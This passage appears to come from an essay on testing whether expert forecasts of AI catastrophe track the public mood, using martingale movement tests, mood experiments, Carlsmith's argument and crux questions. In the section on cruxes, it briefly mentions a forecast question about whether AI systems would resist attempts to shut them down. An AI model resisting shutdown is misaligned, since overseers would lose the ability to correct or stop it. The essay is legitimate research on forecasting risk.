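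For example, a forecaster whose estimate is 20% might be about to read a report that is equally likely to raise it to 40% or lower it to 0%. The average is 20%, so her present estimate is consistent. If she thought the report had a 70% chance of raising it to 40%, the average would be 28%, and her estimate should already be 28%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this property into a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right probability or the outcome. They measure two things:

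- **Movement:** the sum of the squared changes in the probability p.
- **Uncertainty reduction:** the fall in p(1 − p) from the start to the end. This quantity is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain.

For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, so people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, end up more certain. In the example, either report moves her by 20 points, so movement is 0.2² = 0.04. Her uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It rises to 0.24 if she goes to 40% and falls to zero if she goes to 0%, averaging 0.12. Her uncertainty therefore falls by 0.04 on average, the same as the movement.

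If a researcher's estimate of AI risk goes from 20% to 40% and back twice, each of the four changes adds 0.04, so total movement is 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero.

That doesn't prove she was irrational, even though it looks like someone following the headlines. The equality holds only on average, and some rational people will receive evidence that points one way and then the other. A rational forecaster at 20% can move to 40% at most half the time, because otherwise her expected future probability would exceed 20%. By the same reasoning, one at 40% can move to 20% at most three-quarters of the time. The whole path therefore has a probability of up to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 14%. Anyone searching a large panel would find a few such paths among its rational members.

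Augenblick and Rabin also give a general limit on total movement, which can be exceeded at most 5% of the time. For a path that starts at 20%, the limit is about 2.2, nearly fourteen times the movement of the path above. They consider such limits very conservative and recommend pooling many paths instead. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the pooled paths should have a total movement of at least 3. Nineteen paths like the researcher's would be just enough.

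Estimates of AI catastrophe are usually much lower, which makes the test harder to run. A move from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0025, so it would take 1,200 such moves to reach 3. Asking 1,200 panellists the same question wouldn't help, because they all react to the same news, so their forecasts wouldn't move independently. Researchers would do better to follow many different questions, including some with probabilities nearer 50%.

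Testing forecasts of dates requires more information. A move from 2060 to 2047 may be large or small, depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement in such a forecast should on average equal the fall in its variance, a measure of how far she thinks the true date could be from her forecast. Researchers therefore can't use a survey that collects only each person's central date, but they can at least estimate the variance if it also asks for early and late dates.

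Real forecasters seem to change their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Random noise in the answers would also produce extra movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20%.

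Excess movement can have causes other than mood, such as forgetting older evidence when something new arrives or overreacting to news of any kind. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most weeks bring only weak evidence about AI catastrophe, so experts who follow the subject closely might revise their forecasts too much even if the public mood didn't affect them.

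Researchers can test for mood more directly by using the martingale property. A forecaster's estimate may be more likely to rise than to fall, but nothing she knows today, including the mood, should predict its average change. Researchers would record the mood index each month and track how estimates change afterwards. If estimates made in anxious months fall on average over the following half-year, and those made in calm months don't, the anxious ones were probably too high by the forecasters' own standards. If the mood index doesn't predict later revisions across many questions, that counts against sentiment projection. This test can begin as soon as people have answered twice, whereas the regression of errors on revisions that economists use has to wait for outcomes.

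AI models could provide far more paths than people do. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading models forecast catastrophes and smaller incidents. The models search the web themselves and make new forecasts every week, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their first median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice those of LEAP's experts.

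The test would need paths made up of forecasts by the same model for a fixed date. The dashboard uses the highest-scoring models, so its membership will change, and the four models' first estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Replacing one model could therefore move the median in a week without news. Questions about "the next 12 months" are also unsuitable because they cover a different period each week. Suitable paths would show whether the model follows the mood of the press, but human experts may behave differently.

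### Changing the mood or the news at random

An experiment can separate the effects of mood and evidence more cleanly than a survey alone. Researchers would randomly divide experts into groups before surveying them about AI risk. One group might watch a sad film clip, another a cheerful clip and a third a neutral one, none of them about technology. The groups would know the same things on average, so if those who saw the sad clip gave higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the difference could not have come from evidence.

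A second experiment would test the effect of news. All the experts would first take a quiz on the facts of the attack on Hugging Face. Half would then read a short account of the attack just before the survey, and the other half would read it just after. Researchers could look separately at the experts who already knew the facts. The account would give them almost no new evidence, so if it still raised their estimates, the likely reason would be its vividness or the fear it caused.

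The film-clip experiment tests whether a bad mood from any source makes people more worried about AI. The reminder experiment tests whether recent AI news does so when it's on their minds. Experts might be influenced by the reminder but not by the clips. Both experiments should therefore include the volcano question, since a general bad mood should affect the answers to it but a reminder about AI should not.

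Earlier experiments of this kind mostly used students or the general public, and few asked for probabilities. Experts who have thought about AI risk for years may have settled estimates that a film clip can't change. Including newcomers to the field and asking experts some questions they haven't answered before would help test this. If mood affected only the newcomers' forecasts and the answers to unfamiliar questions, it would matter mainly where people have no ready answer.

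A clear effect would show that mood can change experts' estimates, but not how much the mood of 2026 changed them, because a few unpleasant minutes are very different from months of alarming news and worried colleagues. Finding no effect would be only weak evidence against sentiment projection, since the film clip might have been too mild, or participants might have guessed its purpose and corrected for it.

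The same experiment is easy to run on AI models. Researchers could give identical copies of a model the same facts about AI safety, written in an anxious tone for some copies and a calm tone for others, and compare their forecasts.

### Carlsmith's case that calm is the distortion

These designs could show that estimates are higher in anxious months, but they couldn't immediately show whether the anxious or the calm estimates are mistaken. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written soon after the release of GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the problem is too little fear, while most people who complain about mood assume it is too much. He noticed that each impressive new model made people more worried about an AI catastrophe, even when they had expected AI to improve.

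Carlsmith thinks this happens because people often accept something in the abstract without feeling that it's real. A young man who enlists may agree that the trenches will be terrible and still be shocked when he arrives. Carlsmith's own example is from 2023, when he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. He had fully expected someone to build such a thing, so the paper should hardly have affected him.

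He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. (OpenAI has since released a model with that name, and it is one of the four on the institute's dashboard.) Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she'd put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But she feels calm because GPT-6 is far away, so she says 10%. When the model arrives and is as capable as she expected, she jumps to 50%. Her mistake was the earlier estimate of 10%, though the jump looks like an overreaction to the news.

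Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply that once such AI existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

The martingale property limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Nobody should think there's more than a 1 in x chance that her probability will later be x times as high. A person at 1% should give less than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and less than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If she thinks she will quite likely see a convincing demonstration, and that it would quite likely take her to 10%, her current estimate is too low. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure of doom should be confident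 that she will never become much more hopeful.

One objection is that being close to a danger can distort judgement too. A person who is afraid of flying knows she'll think a crash much more likely once she's on the plane, but that's no reason to raise her estimate today. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust one's future feelings is a judgement call. He usually trusts his because his future self will have seen more. That reply is reasonable for a person who expects to learn something, but it's weaker when the future fear would come mostly from other people's fear.

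People can also become calmer once a new technology arrives. Carlsmith observes that AI systems now do things that once sounded frightening, such as passing coding interviews, and that people quickly get used to them. He thinks a forecaster who expects to be less afraid once the technology arrives should be less afraid now.

A predictable rise in worry may also be rational. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. You are in a boat and think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, you'll pass a sign if there is no waterfall. So you are 80% confident that you'll see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe should likewise expect to worry a little more as it approaches.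 But a jump from 8% to 50% would need some other explanation.

Carlsmith reports that his worry varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that a person can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, and that the parts they remember differ from day to day. This would produce excess movement without any change in the public mood. Carlsmith also warns against taking such consistency rules too literally. If someone's old estimate was careless, the best response is to admit the mistake and correct it, even if the correction looks irrational beside the old number. A large revision can therefore improve a forecast even if it fails the movement test.

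His argument can be partly tested. If calm distorts experts' estimates, those made in calm months should later rise on average, while those made in anxious months should on average stay the same. If fear distorts them, estimates made in anxious months should later fall on average. LEAP's conditional forecasts provide another check. The median expert's estimate for 2100, assuming rapid progress, was 10%. If progress is rapid and the same experts then say 30%, either they learned something else in the meantime or their earlier calm had misled them about how they would react. Neither check can show that the later estimate is correct, because a whole group can become afraid without good reason and remain so.

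### Linking near-term signs to long-run risk

Even a perfect score on near-term questions may be weak evidence of who is right about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find questions that would be more informative. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants discussed the arguments and looked for cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

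The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The best shared crux was whether independent tests would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own, including resisting attempts to shut them down. Rosenberg and colleagues took a typical pair, one from each group, whose estimates were 22.7 points apart. They calculated how far apart the two would be after learning each possible answer, then averaged the results, weighted by how likely each answer was. The average gap was about 21.5 points, so learning the answer would close only about 5% of the disagreement on average.

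Their report gives an example of how informative such a question can be to one person. A worried participant starts with a forecast of 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Her expected forecast is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, as the martingale property requires. The event would change her forecast a lot, but she thinks it is unlikely, and its absence would change it much less.

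The two groups were much closer on longer-term and broader harms. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. One good or bad year for AI safety doesn't settle which starting point is better.

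Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That makes sense if the peers have seen new evidence, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is the likelier reason. But people may also follow their peers to fit in, which could spread a mood through a group of experts without any new evidence. Organisers could test this by showing some panellists, chosen at random, how their colleagues' estimates had changed without giving the reasons.

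For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters to find informative questions. They asked which events would greatly change each person's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and then which further events would matter if those happened. They used the answers to write 75 questions precise enough to resolve. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimates of extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

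The researchers scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change a forecaster's estimate, as a percentage of what she would learn by finding out whether AI caused extinction. A question about a shocking event scores low if the event is very unlikely. They compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative.

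The best question due by 2030, which scored 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. A question about large numbers of deaths and a weak official response by 2050 scored 6.34%. The best of the popular questions scored only 0.28%. These figures are rough because they come from eight people's quick judgements about very unlikely events, but they suggest that researchers who score whichever AI questions are popular will learn almost nothing about extinction risk.

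McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to the forecasters when the questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they revise their estimates as they said they would. That would also test for sentiment projection, because each forecaster stated how much a given event should change her estimate when it hadn't yet happened and she had no reason to be frightened by it. If forecasters revise their estimates by more than they said they would, but only in anxious months, the mood is a likely reason.

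## What can such a test not settle?

Running all of these tests well could still leave important questions open. Catastrophes and changes of mood are too rare for some comparisons to work. Other questions would remain even with perfect data, because a forecast can follow the mood and still be right.

### Quiet years are weak evidence about extinction

Hadshar reports that the median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If each risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the experts' figure is about 0.039% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.005%. The chance of getting through the first ten years without such an extinction is then 99.61% if the experts are right and 99.95% if the superforecasters are. Ten years without extinction would therefore favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to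 1. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 50.1% chance of being right.

| What happens | Probability on the experts' figures | Probability on the superforecasters' figures | Ratio favouring the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction by 2032, with constant yearly risk | 99.61% | 99.95% | 1.003 |
| No extinction by 2030, using their own 2030 forecasts | 99.98% | 99.9999% | 1.0002 |
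| No extinction by 2100 | 97% | 99.62% | 1.027 |

Both groups expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030. The experts put the chance of extinction by then at only 0.02%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. Early years without a catastrophe are therefore even less informative than they would be if the groups had spread the risk evenly over time.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) defends forecasting tournaments, but sets out the critics' objection that it may take centuries to learn who judges rare risks well, and that even then we will have seen only one run of history. On the XPT's figures, assuming a constant yearly risk, it would take about 8,800 years without extinction for the evidence to favour the superforecasters over the experts by 20 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

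Philosophers disagree about whether survival counts as evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes catastrophes that would leave no observers look rarer than they are, because nobody can look back on one. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence. In his example, a woman who catches only big fish in a net with six-inch holes normally learns nothing about small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas argues that life's long survival is likewise evidence that the risk is low. If he is right, the quiet years are evidence of low risk, but they still favour it by only 1.003 to 1.

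An uneventful record also gives an upper limit on a risk, not an estimate of it, as *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* stresses. If the yearly risk of extinction were above 26%, humanity would have less than a 5% chance of lasting ten years. Surviving ten years therefore lets us reject yearly risks above 26% with 95% confidence, but both groups' estimates are hundreds of times lower.

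*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a further problem with very small estimates. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance of a flaw in the argument may be much larger than the probability itself. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, that possibility alone adds ten in a million to the risk.

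### Scoring smaller events instead

The best reply is to score less extreme events that come sooner. Tetlock and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments can track early-warning signs of catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing signs that are closely linked to the long-run danger but not to one another, so that each adds information.

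Scorers have to include the years in which nothing happens. Forecasts tend to get attention only after an extreme event, a problem that *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) calls the Forecaster's Dilemma. Suppose a serious AI incident happens in one year out of ten. One forecaster gives it a 50% chance every year and another gives it 10%. In the year of the incident, the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.81, so the first looks far better. Over all ten years, the first still averages 0.25, but the second averages 0.09.

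The choice of scoring rule also matters for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.02% chance, another gives it 0.0001%, and it happens, both get a Brier score of almost exactly 1, although the first estimate was 200 times higher. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer a logarithmic score, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two forecasters would get −8.5 and −13.8. But if the event doesn't happen, both rules give them nearly the same score.

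A good record on near-term questions can't rule out that long-range forecasts reflect the mood of the moment. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. If mood works the same way, it could distort forecasts for 2100 without affecting forecasts for 2028.

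Even a huge milestone would leave much of the disagreement in place. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for extinction by AI to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. (The follow-up question didn't say what the cause of extinction had to be, so the comparison is rough.)

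### Thousands of respondents but only a few moods

The four AI Impacts surveys had 5,448 respondents in total, but they provide at most four cases for testing the effect of mood. Everyone who answered in autumn 2023 had been exposed to the same open letters and the same excitement about chatbots. If the mood that autumn raised their estimates, it could have raised all of them at once.

Suppose two of the four surveys took place in anxious periods and two in calm ones, and the two from anxious periods produced the highest estimates of risk. Chance alone would produce this match one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two surveys out of four. With three anxious and three calm periods, the figure is one in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers would need at least six separate periods to reach it, and every anxious period would have to produce higher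 estimates than every calm one. If a mood lasts about two years, that takes twelve years. Surveying people every month wouldn't shorten the wait much, because twelve surveys during one long scare cover only one period.

Adding respondents reduces the uncertainty very little. Suppose the average estimate typically moves by 3 percentage points between surveys for reasons unrelated to mood, such as a new AI model, and individual answers typically differ from the average by 23 points. The combined uncertainty in one survey's average is then about 3.3 points with 300 respondents and about 3.0 points with 2,800.

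Economists face the same difficulty. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that the errors of American professional forecasters are significantly correlated, so averaging across a large panel can't remove them. Adding cases from other countries only partly solves the problem. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) notes that common shocks, such as the global financial crisis, affect forecast errors in many countries.

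But such shocks don't affect every country equally. If AI researchers in one country became much more anxious than those in another after the same news, comparing the two groups would be informative even though they were not independent. The experiments described earlier avoid the problem more completely, because researchers assign moods at random and each participant counts as a separate case. But those experiments only test moods that last a few minutes.

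### Warnings that change the outcome

A pessimistic forecast may fail because people acted on it. EUISS gives the example of the millennium bug, a date-handling flaw that many people feared would make older computers fail at the start of 2000. Technicians identified the problem and worked on it, and the crash didn't come. EUISS also cites the ozone layer, whose depletion stopped after a ban on chlorofluorocarbons in 1987. A scorer who looked only at the outcomes would mark both warnings as too gloomy, but the people who gave them may have judged the danger correctly.

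EUISS asserts, without testing it, that the warnings worked. The claim is well founded for the ozone layer, because chemists understand how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone and can measure both gases. To test it for the millennium bug, we would have to compare organisations that repaired their computers with similar ones that didn't. Without that comparison, the quiet New Year is also what we would expect if the danger had been exaggerated. The World Economic Forum article goes further and claims that war with the Soviet Union didn't happen "precisely because" NATO was ready for it. That may be true, but if we count every disaster that doesn't happen as a successful warning, we can never show that a pessimistic forecast was wrong.

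Not every failed forecaster can claim that their warning prevented the disaster. In *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve and, according to EUISS, that nothing could be done about it. The World Economic Forum article includes him among those whose fears prompted the action that proved them wrong, in his case the Green Revolution in farming. But plant breeders had begun developing the new wheat varieties in the 1940s, long before his book. A forecast that disaster will come whatever we do includes a forecast of how people will respond, and that part can be mistaken. Gloom might cause this mistake by making people seem more helpless than they are.

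A forecast of low risk can also make itself wrong. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that such a forecast can lead people to act as though there were no risk, which increases the danger. Forecasts from calm periods would then look too optimistic, and those from anxious periods would look too pessimistic if their warnings led people to reduce the risk. Sentiment projection would produce the same pattern, but the pattern could appear even if every forecaster had judged the evidence perfectly.

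### How far conditional forecasts help

A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by giving separate forecasts for different responses. Suppose she puts the chance of a disaster at 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. If they act and no disaster follows, the outcome is evidence about only her 5% forecast. We can score her 30% warning only if governments do nothing.

The two forecasts also don't show what she thinks government action would achieve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might be sure that a mandate would save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

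The same could happen with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years, and governments would have an 80% chance of restricting AI after an accident and a 10% chance without one. Suppose also that restrictions halve the risk of a later catastrophe, from 20% to 10% if there has been an accident and from 2% to 1% if there hasn't. The correct forecast for the risk of catastrophe is then 7% if governments restrict AI and about 3% if they don't. A reader could easily conclude that the forecaster thinks restrictions are dangerous.

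Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest asking forecasters what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy, so they use reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another group with strong track records. In a randomised experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, this method produced forecasts as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

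Reciprocal scoring, however, is poorly suited to detecting a shared mood. If everyone is anxious, a forecaster scores best by predicting the others' anxious answers. The method relies on good forecasters not expecting one another to be biased, but forecasters with good short-range records may still be swayed by a mood that affects only long-range forecasts.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions beyond 2030, and participants who scored well tended to be less worried. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of experts (only five people), compared with 3% among all experts. Hadshar says superforecasters may have scored well partly because they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other.

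### Scenario studies and surveys are different things

The track record of old scenario studies may be a poor guide to AI surveys because the methods differ so much. A team usually works on a scenario study for months or years, often for a client, and may not give any probabilities. Someone who answers an AI survey usually works alone, spends minutes on it and has to give a number.

A team's final text may not reflect any one person's mood. The European Environment Agency describes a Dutch planning project whose members interpreted the two axes of their scenarios in three contradictory ways. They never agreed, and treated the axes differently in different publications. The text may also depend on what a client will accept. Research on companies suggests that managers may reject scenarios about threats they can do nothing about, so a team that wants to keep its client, unlike a survey respondent,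 has a reason to leave out the worst scenarios.

It isn't clear whether scenario teams or survey respondents should be more open to sentiment projection. Teams have time to reconsider what they wrote in a bad week, but their members may reinforce one another's fears. Survey respondents can't influence each other while they answer, but they have little time to think, and Finucane's students relied somewhat more on their feelings when hurried. The XPT falls between the two, since its participants worked in teams for months but also gave probabilities. Even if we measured how far old scenario studies leaned toward the mood of their time, we would have no good reason to expect surveys to lean by the same amount.

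AI also changes faster than most of the subjects in old studies. The Dutch council had decades of figures on population and oil, and a year's news seldom justified a large change in a population forecast. With AI, a few months can bring strong new evidence, so a large revision is more likely to be justified and harder to distinguish from one caused by a change of mood. The speed also helps, because AI forecasters get many more answers within a few years than the Dutch council did.

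Some of the outcomes are also less clear-cut than, say, the price of oil in 2000. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The answer will depend partly on Bostrom's judgement, which may itself be influenced by the mood of the moment.

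The methods do carry over, because setting the scoring rules beforehand, measuring mood separately and comparing experts with a simple baseline make sense whatever the subject and whoever makes the forecast. The finding about themes probably does too. A review of 20 scenario studies of American national security, cited by the European Environment Agency, found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns. Survey organisers choose questions the way scenario teams choose topics, so current concerns may influence the people who write AI surveys more than those who answer them.

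### Mood can carry information

Finding that experts' estimates rise with the general alarm wouldn't refute the estimates, because the alarm may reflect real information. Tetlock and colleagues note that the warning signs of the COVID-19 pandemic became much stronger in the autumn of 2019. An expert who grew more worried that winter because her colleagues were worried would have been right.

How much an expert's alarm should count depends on how often she raises it when there is no danger. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures for superforecasters, roughly based on past tournaments. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how an alarm, or the lack of one, should change the odds of danger.

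| How readily she raises the alarm | Alarms when danger is real | Alarms when it isn't | An alarm multiplies the odds by | No alarm multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Fairly readily | 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Very readily | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

An anxious mood might make experts raise the alarm more readily without making them any worse at telling real dangers from false ones. Their alarms would then be weaker evidence of danger, but still some evidence. Someone who thought a danger had a 5% chance of being real should raise that to about 14% after an alarm from a reluctant expert, but only to about 5.5% after an alarm from one who raises them very readily. An expert who stays calm in a month when nearly everyone else is alarmed, however, provides much stronger evidence of safety than she would in a quiet month.

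These figures come from questions whose events had a 10–90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues expect training to improve forecasts less as events become rarer, and admit that nobody knows at what point it stops helping. For extinction, there are no past cases from which to estimate how often experts' alarms are false.

### A biased belief can still be true

Even if the tests showed that mood had raised experts' estimates of AI risk, it wouldn't follow that the risk is low. Fear may lead a passenger to believe that her plane has a fault, and she may still be right. Whether we should believe that the plane has a fault depends on the evidence. This is close to the principle Thomas uses about survival.

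The cause of a belief matters more to people who rely on it second-hand. A legislator who can't assess the technical arguments treats the expert's estimate as evidence, and it is weaker evidence if the expert would have said much the same whatever the facts were. If the legislator knows how large the bias is, she can subtract it. In the example at the start, a researcher's estimate rose from 5% in the spring to 15%, when the evidence justified 9.5%. Subtracting the effect of mood leaves 9.5%, which is still nearly double the spring estimate.

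Usually she will know only that mood had some influence, so she should give the estimate less weight. That moves her toward whatever her other evidence suggests, which may be higher or lower. Suppose the expert says 15% and her other evidence suggests 4%. If she weights the two equally, she gets 9.5%, and if she gives the expert only a quarter of the total weight, she gets about 6.8%. But if her other evidence suggests 25%, the same change raises her estimate from 20% to 22.5%.

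The World Economic Forum article claims that whether people feel hope or fear about the future depends more on their personality than on what they know. If that is a reason to distrust the fearful, it applies equally to the hopeful. An expert's estimate of 1% from a complacent year deserves as much skepticism as one of 15% from an anxious year.
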